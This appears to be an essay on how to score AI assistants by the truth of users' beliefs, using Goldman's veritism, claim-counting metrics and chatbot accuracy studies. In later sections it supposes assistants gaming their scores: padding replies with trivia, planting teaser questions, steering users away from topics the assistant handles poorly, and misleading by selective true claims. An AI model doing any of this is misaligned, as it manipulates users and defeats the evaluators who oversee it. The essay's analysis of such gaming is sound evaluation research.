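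Users of real chatbots can also check an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

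Some people checked the chatbot's answers much more than others, but whether an answer was right hardly affected whether they checked it. Eighty-two participants consulted ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, so trust made no clear difference overall. These effects balanced because the researchers made half the answers wrong. With a more accurate chatbot, trusting users would presumably do better than others.

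Giving some participants the chatbot's answers in a warmer style, with emojis and an opening compliment on the question, made them agree with wrong answers more often than participants who got the same answers in a neutral style. Checking ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers. Consulting another AI tool did, though the people who chose to do so may have differed in other ways.

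## Why not count every true belief?

Goldman's score counts a true belief only if it answers a question that interests someone. Without that restriction, a user could get as much credit for learning a stranger's telephone number as for learning the right dose of a medicine. Some philosophers think the restriction creates a serious problem for veritism, even though it looks like common sense.

Goldman does not count every true belief because some truths seem too trivial to be worth knowing. Grimm's *Epistemic Normativity* repeats three of his examples: the 323rd entry in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, the swimmer who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Summer Olympics, and the full name of the composer Domenico Scarlatti's maternal grandmother. If every truth counted, memorising a telephone directory would be a fine intellectual achievement. The philosopher William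 Alston mentioned the common complaint that someone who only wanted to collect truths could not spend her time better than by memorising one.

Using V-value without the restriction would make the problem worse. Suppose a woman is undecided about whether a doctor should look at a mole on her arm. She asks an assistant, learns that one should, and gains 0.50. The assistant then adds ten names from the Wichita directory. She knew none of them, so each one raises her degree of belief in the right answer from almost 0 to 1. Her average gain over the eleven questions is about 0.95. The assistant has nearly doubled its score by adding names she will never need.

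### Does every truth have some value?

Some philosophers accept that knowing even these names has some value. Michael Lynch holds that it is good, as far as it goes, to believe even the most trivial truth, although other things are usually more worth doing. Jonathan Kvanvig agrees. He thinks our interest in truth is general, so it extends to any particular truth unless something overrides it. Both connect this interest with curiosity, which seems to have no natural limits.

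Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, doubts that curiosity works like this. If you found a sheet of paper face down on a library desk, you would probably turn it over. But if truth in general attracted you, you might just as well count the motes of dust on the desk, or form new beliefs by joining old ones with "and". Grimm suggests that you have a more specific motive, such as wanting to return the paper to its owner or to find out someone else's business.

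Kvanvig and Lynch can reply that such motives only make the paper more interesting than the dust, and that life is too short to count the dust. Grimm therefore imagines being immortal and still sees nothing worthwhile in counting it. Marian David points out that religious believers usually regard God as all-knowing, which suggests that believing every truth is an ideal. Grimm answers that what is good for God may not be good for us.

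The thought about immortality isn't conclusive, because something can have value without having any appeal, as Grimm acknowledges. A comparison is harder for Lynch to answer. Suppose one person spends a free evening learning 200 directory entries, and another spends it learning how stars form. If all truths have the same small value, the first person has probably spent the evening better, intellectually. Lynch can't object that the entries took too much time, since both people spent the same amount. He could say that some truths are worth more than others, but then he would need a way to weigh them.

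### Counting only topics of interest

To leave out trivial truths, Goldman (2002) proposed in *The Unity of the Epistemic Virtues* that the basic intellectual value is "a high degree of truth-possession on topics of interest". He called this a slight revision. Alston similarly limited the goal to matters of interest or importance.

Some philosophers of science argued that inquirers want general or simple theories as well as true ones. Goldman replied that generality is a special aim of science. In everyday life, a person may care more about a particular fact, such as where she left her keys, than about any law of nature. What she wants to know depends on her interests at the time, so counting only true beliefs on topics of interest can accommodate both scientific and everyday inquiry.

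On this view, no subject is trivial in itself. The 323rd entry in the phone directory matters to anyone who needs to call the person listed there. An evaluator therefore doesn't need a list of worthless subjects, but she does have to decide whose interests to consider.

### A careless count of dust

Grimm argues in *Epistemic Normativity* that the revision is substantial. He criticizes a popular account of justified or rational belief, which he attributes to Goldman, Alston and Lynch. On this account, a belief is justified or rational if it promotes whatever has basic intellectual value, and unjustified or irrational if it fails to.

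Suppose you carelessly count the motes of dust on your desk and conclude that there are eighteen. Your belief is unjustified even if it's right. But if only truths of interest have value, and the number of motes interests nobody, it's hard to see what value your careless count has failed to promote. If every truth has value, we can explain why the belief is unjustified, but then memorising the directory becomes worthwhile again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about rational beliefs. Someone with excellent evidence about how often the letter "y" appears in a certain position in an article could rationally believe what the evidence supports, even if he didn't care about the answer.

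Goldman might say that you would not have formed a belief about the dust unless you had some interest in it. Grimm replies that your interest was only practical, because you wanted to put off your work, whereas the account needs an interest that comes from curiosity. He is right that wanting to pass the time is different from wanting to know the number. But a score for practices need not exclude practical interests. Goldman himself said that people seek information for practical reasons as well as out of curiosity, and someone who asks an assistant about a medicine usually has a practical reason.

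In any case, the dilemma is a weak objection to V-value, because V-value doesn't grade beliefs as justified or unjustified. An evaluator can leave dust out of the question set without approving of the careless count.

An evaluator could even test people on trivial questions without thinking the answers worth knowing. Sosa's comparison with coffee making applies here, since people can judge coffee by its taste without thinking that great taste matters for its own sake. Grimm objects that when we call a belief unjustified, we don't just rate a performance but also give the believer a reason to reconsider. That is a fair objection to Sosa's account of justification, but an evaluator comparing two assistants only needs to rate their performance.

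Goldman's theory of justified belief is more vulnerable, though he has a partial defence. On his view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the belief itself is false. Careless counting also leads people astray when they count pills or votes, so he can call the belief about dust unjustified. But a man might count carefully whenever anyone might care about the result and carelessly only when he counts dust. His carelessness never deprives anyone of a truth of interest, yet his belief about the dust still seems unjustified. Goldman could still judge careless counting in general, but he would have to explain why that is the right description of what the man does.

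The restriction also has the awkward result that false beliefs about topics that don't interest the user presumably don't lower the score, since true ones don't raise it. An assistant could correctly tell a user how to apply for a visa, add a made-up story about the embassy's architect, and lose no points as long as the user had no interest in architects.

### True belief as a common good

Grimm's own solution to the dilemma gives a reason to count such errors. Most people don't care whether Hubert Humphrey, the former American vice president, was an only child, but his biographer would, and might rely on someone who had picked up an answer somewhere. Similarly, a fact-checker might need an entry from the Wichita directory. We can't predict what other people will need to know, so Grimm thinks we all have an obligation to be good sources of information, whatever the subject.

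He compares true belief to clean water. Imagine a man whose servant follows him everywhere with all the water he will ever want to drink. The man has no personal use for the water under a bridge they cross, but it would still be wrong of him to tip a barrel of sludge into it, because other people may depend on it.

This doesn't fully explain why careless beliefs are bad. If the last survivor of a shipwreck, with nobody left to inform, guessed the number of specks of dust on her table and believed her guess, she would still be believing badly. Grimm could say that she might need the answer herself one day, but that seems a weak reason to criticise her now.

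The proposal works better for a practice with millions of users. An assistant's mistake about Humphrey may be harmless to nearly every reader but still mislead the biographer. The proposal also suggests treating errors differently from omissions, since polluting a lake is worse than failing to add water to it. Grimm takes no general position on whether we must seek out truths that don't interest us. An evaluator could reasonably penalize false trivia without rewarding true trivia.

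### Do trivial truths contain less truth?

Treanor (2012) argues in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* that the objection from trivial truths rests on a mistake about quantity. He compares two truths: the distance between two grains of sand, and the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer would rather learn about the stars. Philosophers usually conclude that she must want something besides truth, such as importance.

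Treanor offers a simpler explanation. If Affan has a daughter and a son, it is better to know about both children than only about the daughter, because someone who knows about both knows more of the truth. We don't need to value anything besides truth to explain this. The sentence about stars may likewise contain more truth than the sentence about sand. Treanor compares measuring truth by counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs. Grammar is a poor guide to how much a sentence contains. Bertrand Russell pointed out, for example, that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now.

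A later paper, Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value*, argues that a more careful count would not help. If everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and in a tourist pamphlet about a ruined Scottish castle were true, the encyclopedia would obviously contain more truth. The number of sentences can't explain this, because an editor could turn the whole encyclopedia into one sentence. Some early twentieth-century philosophers hoped to break every statement down into basic facts that one could count, but Treanor very much doubts that ordinary language can be broken down this way.

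He adds that counting truths would fail as a measure even if it were possible. The pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopedia, but each leaves out infinitely many truths, and probably the same infinite number, so the difference can't be one of number. An evaluator compares finite answers and so can ignore this argument, but must still decide what to count as one truth.

Treanor shows that preferring the truth about stars doesn't prove that we want something besides truth. But he doesn't say how to measure the amount of truth in a sentence, and he allows that truth may not be the only goal. The amount of truth would also be a poor guide to what an assistant should tell people. "Your bus leaves at 9:15" presumably contains much less truth than a theory of how stars form, but it's what a person at the bus stop wants to know.

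Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also rejects counting. He thinks that caring about truth already means caring about significant truths, just as a good mapmaker shows a region's main features before filling in every detail of one corner. Learning how many spoons are in a cupboard adds very little to anyone's map of reality. Pritchard distinguishes this kind of significance from practical usefulness and says that a good inquirer should attend to both, so he can allow for the bus example. But a region's main features depend partly on what the map is for, since a walker needs footpaths shown and a geologist needs rock types. Pritchard accepts that a place can have several good maps, so an evaluator must still ask what a particular user wanted to find out.

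### Counting the claims in a long answer

Researchers who test long AI answers face a practical version of this problem, because they usually count claims. An assistant can score higher by padding its answers if they reward the number of correct claims, or by saying very little if they reward the proportion that are correct.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, measures an answer's precision, meaning the share of its claims that a source supports. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) explains that the metric breaks an AI-written biography into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. An assistant that wrote only that a person was born in 1950 could get full marks.

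The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the answer into claims, as one would expect from Treanor's argument. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who died in 1944" has the wrong year, since she died in 1934. Half of its claims are correct if "was a Polish physicist" counts as one claim, but two-thirds are correct if "was Polish" and "was a physicist" count separately.

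In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced a method called SAFE, which checks claims by searching the web, and a measure called F1@K, which gives credit for completeness as well as precision. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in long answers, sets out the two parts. If an answer contains n claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / n

recall = the smaller of S / K and 1

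F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain. Once an answer has K correct claims, adding more can't increase its recall. This limits the reward for padding, but how well it does so depends on the choice of K. Jafari and colleagues report that Wei's team set K at the median number of claims that a group of models produced. They object that this makes K depend on the behaviour of the models under test, when the right length depends on what the person asked and how much detail she wanted.

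Suppose a woman asks what she should do if a pan of oil catches fire. A short answer makes five correct claims: she should turn off the heat if she safely can, not throw water on the fire, not move the pan, leave and close the door, and call the fire service. A long answer makes 40 claims, of which 36 are correct. It includes the advice about turning off the heat and calling the fire service, but omits the other three points. The remaining 38 are about the history of frying and the properties of cooking oils, and four of them are wrong.

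If K is 20, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1@K of 0.40. The long answer has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.95. The short answer scores higher only if K is 5 or less.

Jafari and colleagues replace K with a list of facts that the answer should include, taken from documents on the subject. An AI judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the topic. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them into a single measure of importance. They then calculate

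weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all the facts on the list

Suppose the list for the pan fire contains the five pieces of advice and five background facts, all of which appear in the long answer. The advice gets top ratings, so each piece has an importance of 1. Each background fact gets 1 for relevance and 2 for centrality, which gives it an importance of 0.125 if the two ratings count equally.

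The last two rows of the table show V-values for a reader who starts out undecided on every point and believes everything she reads. One row covers only the five safety questions, and the other covers all 43 points that appear in either answer.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 5 | 36 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F1@K, with K = 20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Recall of listed facts, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.70 |
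| Recall of listed facts, weighted | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| V-value, safety questions only | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| V-value, every point in either answer | +0.06 | +0.37 |

If every truth counts, the long answer has the higher V-value, even though it never warns the reader not to throw water on burning oil. The short answer scores higher on weighted recall and on the V-value for the safety questions, because both measures give little or no credit for the history of frying. It also scores higher on precision, but only because the long answer contains a few mistakes. If all 40 of the long answer's claims had been correct, the two would have tied on precision.

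Jafari and colleagues also found that real models gained little from writing more. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list, while GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini covered 44.4% of the facts and GPT-4o-mini 42.6%, but the evidence supported only 28.6% of Gemini's claims, compared with 38.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken. Unsupported claims were more often absent from the documents than contradicted by them, so the low percentages don't mean that most of the claims were false.

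Weighting facts by importance resembles Goldman's restriction to topics of interest, but the AI judge rates each fact's relevance to the question as written. A cook and a chemist who typed the same question about burning oil would get the same weights, although the chemist might want to know about the oil's properties.

No single measure has replaced the older ones. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that most work on long answers still measures precision. It also criticises the weighted measures because they still treat an answer as a list of separate facts and can't fully capture how the facts should be ordered or grouped, and it proposes a structured marking scheme instead. For example, someone who phoned the fire service from the burning kitchen before leaving and closing the door would have followed every item on the list, but in a dangerous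 order.

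## Whose interests decide which questions count?

An evaluator who follows Goldman and counts only topics of interest must decide what it means to be interested in a topic. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is chatting to an AI assistant about his medicines. He wonders whether warfarin was named after a research foundation in Wisconsin, which it was. He has not wondered whether he can also safely take ibuprofen for his bad knee. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and he would want to know that as soon as the question occurred to him. He also drinks heavily, which adds to the risk, but he would rather not hear about it.

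These questions interest him in three senses. He finds the one about the name interesting. He would find the one about ibuprofen interesting if he thought of it. Knowing the answer to the one about drinking would serve his interests, whether or not he cares about the question.

Goldman recognised two sources of interest, curiosity and practical concerns, but they don't settle whether a question counts when someone doesn't want the answer. In the practical examples that Grimm (2008) quotes from Goldman's 1999 book, people ask for a doctor's diagnosis or compare car prices, so they already want an answer.

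People can also want answers that would do them no good, such as how a film will end, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia also reports an argument by the philosopher Allan Hazlett that true beliefs about what other people think of us are generally worse for us than flattering false ones. People with an accurate idea of how others see them tend to be more depressed than people with an inflated one, though this could be because depression makes people less inclined to flatter themselves. But suppose Hazlett is right, and a woman asks an assistant what her colleagues probably meant by their comments on her work. If only useful answers counted, a correct reply would get no credit. It seems better to count it as an intellectual gain and consider the harm separately, as Goldman did with other values that conflict with truth.

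Philosophers also disagree about what a curious person wants. In a survey of work on epistemic value, Whitcomb (2012) reports that some, including Goldman, have described curiosity as a desire for true belief, and others as a desire for knowledge. On the second view, a user who accepts a correct answer on bad grounds has not got what she wanted, even though the assistant gets full credit on V-value.

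### Is it still an intellectual score?

Critics have suggested that a theory that bases its scores on people's interests is not a theory of intellectual value. As Fallis (2006) describes it in *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology*, the objection is that Goldman's theory makes whether one outcome is intellectually better than another depend partly on interests that are not intellectual. For example, learning a train timetable counts in a man's favour if he has a train to catch, but may not if he cancels the trip.

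Grimm (2011), in *What Is Interesting?*, makes a similar complaint. Most of what occupies him during the day interests him, such as whether his train is late, where his dentist's office is and what is on sale at the supermarket, but he thinks it would be bizarre to say he cares about these things from a purely intellectual point of view. Even memorising a telephone directory would interest him if a maniac threatened to kill him unless he did it. Grimm concludes that Goldman and Alston need a narrower idea of topics that are interesting from an intellectual point of view, and that neither supplies one.

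One way to decide which questions count is to make the importance of a truth independent of what anyone wants. Whitcomb cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who in 1993 tied significance to laws of nature and to the classification of things into natural kinds. Grimm cites Kitcher's 2002 article on Goldman's project for the claim that some truths matter more than others even when they have no practical benefit. For example, physicists at CERN would learn something important if they found that every known particle had a dark-matter counterpart, but nobody would by counting the sand in a patch of the Sahara. If that is right, an evaluator could weight truths by their significance without considering the user's practical concerns.

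Kitcher did not always explain significance this way. Grimm lists his 2001 book among the attempts to explain importance by curiosity, and thinks such attempts are mistaken. Someone who can't remember who sang a familiar song may stop everything else to find out, but that doesn't make the question interesting. People can also recognise that a topic is interesting without pursuing it. Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* was a best-seller for years, although many buyers apparently gave up after a few pages. Grimm suggests that they still found cosmology interesting but decided it was too difficult for them.

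Grimm himself proposes that interesting topics are instances of a few basic questions: what there is, how it works, and how it got to be that way. He sees a difficulty with this, since the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is also a fact about what there is.

Even a successful account of this kind would be a poor basis for scoring most AI assistants. A reply about dark matter would not help the man on warfarin, however significant the physics. An objective measure might suit an assistant that teaches physics, because part of its job is to introduce students to what matters in the subject.

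A better reply to the objection is that a practical interest in a question differs from a practical interest in a particular answer. Grimm describes a dying hospital patient who convinces himself, against the evidence, that he will recover. The belief may keep his spirits up in his last days, so it might well score highly on a purely practical measure, but it lowers V-value. If an assistant's reassurance raises his confidence in his recovery from 0.50 to 0.90 and he then dies, his belief in the truth has fallen by 0.40. The error counts because he is intensely interested in the question, and it counts heavily if the evaluator weights questions by interest. His interests affect which beliefs the evaluator examines, but they don't make a false belief count as a gain.

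In *On Epistemic Agency*, Ahlstrom (2010) defends a veritist view on which the value of a practice depends on how far it gives people true answers to the questions they pose. He thinks epistemology can offer a good deal of guidance on which methods people should use to answer their questions, but much less on which questions they should pose. He doesn't consider this a flaw, because he thinks intellectual evaluation has a specialised job.

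The critics are still right that two evaluators could agree about every change in every user's beliefs and yet rank the same two assistants differently, because they had different users in mind. Anyone who wants a single ranking for everybody has to accept an objective measure of significance, even though such a measure takes no account of what people ask.

### How much should interest matter?

Fallis accepts that the score depends on non-intellectual interests and argues that it must. He wants a theory of intellectual value to guide real people who are trying to bring about good outcomes for themselves and others, and he thinks Goldman's theory relies too little on interests to do that. Under the simplest restriction to topics of interest, a question counts fully or not at all, so a faint curiosity about a drug's name counts as much as an urgent need to know whether the drug is safe. Fallis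 proposes weighting the value of each true belief by how interested people are in the topic.

An evaluator can do this by multiplying the change in belief on each question by a weight, adding up the results and dividing by the total of the weights:

weighted V = (w₁ × change₁ + w₂ × change₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose two assistants discuss warfarin with the same kind of users. Assistant A raises users' belief in the truth by 0.40 on whether ibuprofen makes the drug more dangerous, and by 0.10 on whether the drug's name comes from the foundation. Assistant B raises it by 0.10 on the ibuprofen question and by 0.50 on the name question. The table gives their scores under three sets of weights, with the weight for the ibuprofen question listed first.

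| Assistant | Change on ibuprofen | Change on the name | Equal weights | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.16 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.42 |

B wins if the two questions count equally. For patients who take the drug, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are more reasonable, and A wins easily. For someone compiling a quiz about the names of medicines, the weights in the last column might be right. A overtakes B when the question about ibuprofen has about 57% of the total weight, so an evaluator who is sure that this question matters at least one and a half times as much as the one about the name can choose A without choosing exact weights.

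This example supports Fallis, because a ranking that put B first would be useless to someone choosing an assistant for a clinic. In his earlier paper on information ethics, Fallis also argues that knowledge leads to so many other goods that it is often easier to treat it as a stand-in for them than to measure each one. He thinks non-intellectual considerations can't be kept out when knowledge has this role. Weighting the questions equally would make knowledge a bad stand-in here, since a patient's health depends far more on the ibuprofen than on the name.

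The same paper warns against counting a benefit twice. If an evaluator gives the ibuprofen question a high weight because a mistake could cause a haemorrhage, she can't add the haemorrhages prevented as a separate benefit. She could avoid this by using the weighted score when she has no health data and equal weights when she does. But with equal weights, B could still look intellectually better than A, and a patient who badly wanted to know about ibuprofen might not accept that, whatever happened to his health.

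Goldman was more cautious. Fallis quotes him as saying that "sensitivity to relative amounts of interest should play a modest role" in judging a practice. He did not want epistemology to give up its concern with truth for "a more purely pragmatic enterprise". Yet he also discussed a ship's crew whose members need to know different things, and accepted that a good practice would give each member the knowledge they need, even if the crew's average knowledge was not high. Fallis adds that a captain who organises her crew this way wants knowledge to reach the people who need it, and doesn't value ignorance or error above knowledge.

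It is hard to say how large a modest role for interest would be in practice. If interest raised the weight on ibuprofen only from 0.50 to 0.55, B would still win, by 0.28 to about 0.27. At 0.60, A would win by 0.28 to 0.26. Goldman's advice therefore doesn't determine which assistant is better. Neither does the general idea that truths differ in value. Pritchard can accept that idea without tying a truth's value to how much a particular person wants to know it.

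Weighting by desire also has an uncomfortable consequence when information is harmful. Fallis describes a disaffected teenager who learns to make bombs from a book. He grants that the teenager's knowledge is an intellectual gain, although it would clearly be better, all things considered, if the boy had remained ignorant. Under this weighting, an assistant would get more credit for giving him the recipe the more he wanted it. A veritist can reply that other values override the gain, but increasing the gain makes the score an even worse guide to what the assistant should have done. If the weights instead reflected what would serve the boy, the recipe would presumably count for little, but the evaluator would be substituting her own judgment of what is good for him for his.

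### Questions that users do not ask

An assistant can often guess what else a user needs to know. Suppose the man on warfarin has already mentioned the drug and his drinking, and has said he doesn't want to talk about the drinking. He then asks only whether ibuprofen generally works better than paracetamol for an arthritic knee, and the true answer is yes.

The assistant could answer only the question. It could also warn him about combining ibuprofen with warfarin, which he would want to know. Or it could give that warning and mention the alcohol too. The numbers in the table are invented changes in his degree of belief in the truth, chosen on the assumption that the remark about drinking irritates him and makes him read the rest of the reply less carefully.

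| Reply | Ibuprofen or paracetamol | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Alcohol with warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer and ibuprofen warning | +0.40 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Answer and both warnings | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

If only the question he asked counts, all three replies score +0.40, even though the first might lead him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. An evaluator who scores replies only on the questions users type will miss some of the most important differences between assistants.

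If the evaluator adds the question the user would want answered, the averages are +0.20, +0.45 and +0.35. The reply with the ibuprofen warning now has the highest average, as it should. He did not ask for the warning, but giving it is not high-handed, because the assistant is acting on a wish he would recognise as his own.

If all three questions count equally, the averages are +0.13, +0.30 and +0.27. The reply with only the ibuprofen warning still has the highest average, even though telling him about alcohol now counts. Unwelcome information can distract a reader from information he would have welcomed. If the irritation had lowered his score on the ibuprofen question by less than 0.10, the reply with both warnings would have had the highest average. To find out which reaction is more realistic, a researcher would have to test what people believe after reading each version, because a test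 of the answers alone would rate the most complete reply highest either way.

Even if the reply with both warnings leaves him better informed overall, the assistant has still raised a subject he asked it to leave alone, and has done so for his own good. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, in order to improve what they believe. Withholding information to prevent error is another form of it. A single sentence about alcohol is a mild case, since he can skip it. It would be much more serious if the assistant refused to discuss his knee until he had read about his liver, or returned to the subject every time he mentioned dinner.

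His expressed wish matters. If he had never mentioned the subject, the assistant would have had to guess whether he would want to know, and most people taking a drug would want to know what makes it dangerous. Whose good is at stake also matters. If he were asking whether he could drive his grandchildren home after four whiskies, a warning would protect the children too, so the assistant would need no paternalistic reason to give it.

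Ahlstrom defends some epistemic paternalism. He argues that people are biased and overconfident, so they won't reliably correct themselves, and that this gives us reason to require them to use methods that have proved more accurate. In medical diagnosis, for example, he thinks practitioners should often rely on a statistical prediction model instead of their own judgment. In his view, people are often better off gathering less information and reading off the result of a simple algorithm.

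This is a strong form of paternalism, but it is about methods. A doctor who has to use the model is still trying to answer her own question, which is what is wrong with the patient. Someone could accept Ahlstrom's case for the model and still deny that an assistant may decide what the man on warfarin ought to be asking. That position is consistent with Ahlstrom's claim that epistemology offers little guidance on which questions people should pose.

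An evaluator can't stay neutral about which questions count, because her choice determines whether an assistant gets credit for telling users an unwelcome truth. If she counts only the questions users ask, the assistant gets no credit for volunteering information. If she counts everything that would serve users to know, it gets credit for overriding their wishes, at least when they take in what it says. For an ordinary assistant, it seems best to count what users would want to know if they thought of it, since this rewards the ibuprofen warning but not the remark about drinking. She can report separately how much users learned about matters they needed to understand but preferred to avoid. If a hospital uses the assistant to prepare patients for surgery, she might reasonably include those matters in the main score, because patients can't give informed consent without understanding the risks.

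The condition "if they thought of it" is open to dispute. A man who has never considered the effect of alcohol on warfarin might say that he would want to know, then change his mind when he realised what the answer was likely to be. The evaluator has to describe the question without giving away the answer, but even the description may reveal most of it.

### Can an assistant change the interests it is scored by?

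Conversations affect what people want to know as well as what they believe. Grimm traces to William James the view that curiosity is a response to a gap in one's information. Some psychologists have since distinguished two kinds, one that feels like interest and another that feels like deprivation. The forgotten singer seems to produce the second kind.

An assistant can easily create such a gap. It could end a reply about warfarin by remarking that the drug's name has a surprising origin. The user, who had never thought about the name, now wants to know, and the assistant tells her. If the evaluator counts whatever interests users at the end of a conversation, the assistant gets credit for satisfying a curiosity it created. A developer who wanted a higher score could train the assistant to end every reply with a teaser about something it was sure to get right.

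An assistant could also raise its score by making people less curious. Assistant B is weak on drug interactions and good on names. With weights of 0.8 on interactions and 0.2 on names, it scored +0.18 and lost to A. Suppose it gradually persuades its users that interactions are a dull subject best left to doctors and that the history of medicines is fascinating, until the right weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Its score rises to +0.42, but nobody has learned anything more about warfarin, and B's users may be in greater danger because they have stopped asking about it.

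Measuring people's interests before they use the assistant, and keeping those weights, prevents both tricks but denies credit for helping people develop valuable new interests. Grimm observes that professors try to get their students to see what is fascinating about philosophy, history or physics. A student who arrives to meet a degree requirement and leaves wanting to know how stars form has gained something, and so has a patient who learns from an assistant that drug interactions exist and are worth asking about. Under the original weights, what they went on to learn about these subjects might count for almost nothing.

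A better remedy is to ask similar people who have not used the assistant. The evaluator could give them a plain list of questions, including some that would not have occurred to them, and ask how much they would like to know each answer. Most people on warfarin would probably rather know about ibuprofen than about the origin of the drug's name. What the patient learned about interactions would then count as an important gain, and the teaser would add little to the score, because few people would have rated the name highly without it. B could not improve its score by changing its users' tastes, since the weights would come from people it had never talked to.

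This method works less well for the physics student. People who have never studied a subject may rate its questions low because they can't yet see why anyone cares about them, and a good teacher changes that. The evaluator could also ask people who have studied physics, but they chose to spend their time on it and will tend to rate its questions highly. She could ask former students, some months after the course, whether they are glad they became interested. Their answers would help distinguish a lasting interest from a passing one, although a very persuasive assistant might have shaped those answers too.

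## Who picks the questions, and can true answers mislead?

Even an evaluator who knows how much each topic matters to users has to write the questions. She chooses which of the many questions people might care about to include, and how finely to divide a topic into separate questions. She also decides whether to ask about facts the assistant never mentioned. Any of these choices can change an assistant's score, or even switch it between positive and negative, while users' beliefs stay the same.

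Suppose a woman with heart disease asks an assistant about triptans, a common type of migraine drug. The assistant tells her nine true things in their favour, such as that they often work within two hours, ease nausea as well as pain, and come as a nasal spray. It doesn't mention that triptans narrow blood vessels, which makes them dangerous for her. Her degree of belief in each of the nine truths rises from 0.50 to 0.90, but her degree of belief that triptans are unsafe for her, which is also true, falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

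Her average gain over the ten questions is (9 × 0.40 − 0.40) / 10, or +0.32, but the change is −0.40 on the question that should decide whether she takes the drug. An evaluator who drew questions only from the assistant's reply would leave that one out and report an average gain of +0.40. An evaluator who checked the reply claim by claim would give it full marks.

The woman's mistake can come from sensible reasoning. Suppose she assumes that the assistant would mention a serious danger five times out of six if there were one. By Bayes' rule, its silence lowers her degree of belief that the drug is unsafe from 0.60 to

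(0.60 × 1/6) / (0.60 × 1/6 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.20

If the assistant really mentions such dangers only a quarter of the time, her belief should have fallen only to 0.53. The true statements mislead her because she trusts the assistant to be complete as well as accurate.

### Dividing a topic into questions

The evaluator could replace the nine questions about benefits with one, "Would it help my migraines?" If the woman's belief in the true answer also rises by 0.40, the average over the two questions is zero. The evaluator could instead keep one question about benefits and split safety into nine, such as whether the drug could cause a heart attack and whether she should see a doctor before taking it. If her belief in the truth falls by 0.40 on each, the average is −0.32. The same conversation can score anything from +0.32 to −0.32, depending on how the evaluator divides the topic.

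She can limit this effect by giving each heading a fixed share of the score, then dividing that share among the heading's questions. If benefits and safety each get half, the score is zero however many questions she writes under either. But she still has to choose the headings, and adding "cost" or "convenience" would reduce safety's share.

The problem also occurs in real tests. For their trial of chatbots and search engines, Luettgau and colleagues wrote eight true and eight false statements on each of four topics. One true statement on immigration was that most studies find that non-EU migrants cost the British economy more than they add to it, and one false statement was that experts think these migrants benefit it overall. Both statements concern the same point, so someone who changed her mind about it could gain or lose twice.

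### The questions researchers choose

Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from reports by think tanks with different political leanings, which is a reasonable safeguard against partisan bias. The statements are the kind of fact think tanks publish, for example that housing asylum seekers costs more than £8 million a day, or that a prison place costs about as much as sending a pupil to Eton.

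Whoever writes the questions usually writes the answers too, and can get them wrong. One statement on the list, marked as true, is that renewables provide 50% of Britain's energy. In fact they supply about half of its electricity but a much smaller share of its total energy, which includes petrol and gas for heating. A chatbot that explained the difference would have lowered its users' scores. One bad statement out of 64 is unlikely to have changed the overall result, but it would matter more in a shorter test.

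In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used AI models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. In the largest collection, WildChat, 18.7% of political conversations concerned policy and legislation, about the same share concerned government services, and only 4.8% concerned elections and voting. Across the three collections, users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages, and for help with writing or with documents in most of the rest.

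Someone who asks how to appeal against a benefits decision may learn a good deal that questions about asylum costs or Eton would not measure. This doesn't invalidate the British trial, which tested both tools on the same statements. But the trial would not show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine at explaining an official letter and worse at finding a recent figure.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tried to use voters' own questions to test seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* describes how they took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

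In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was outdated or wrong. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Across all types of question, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

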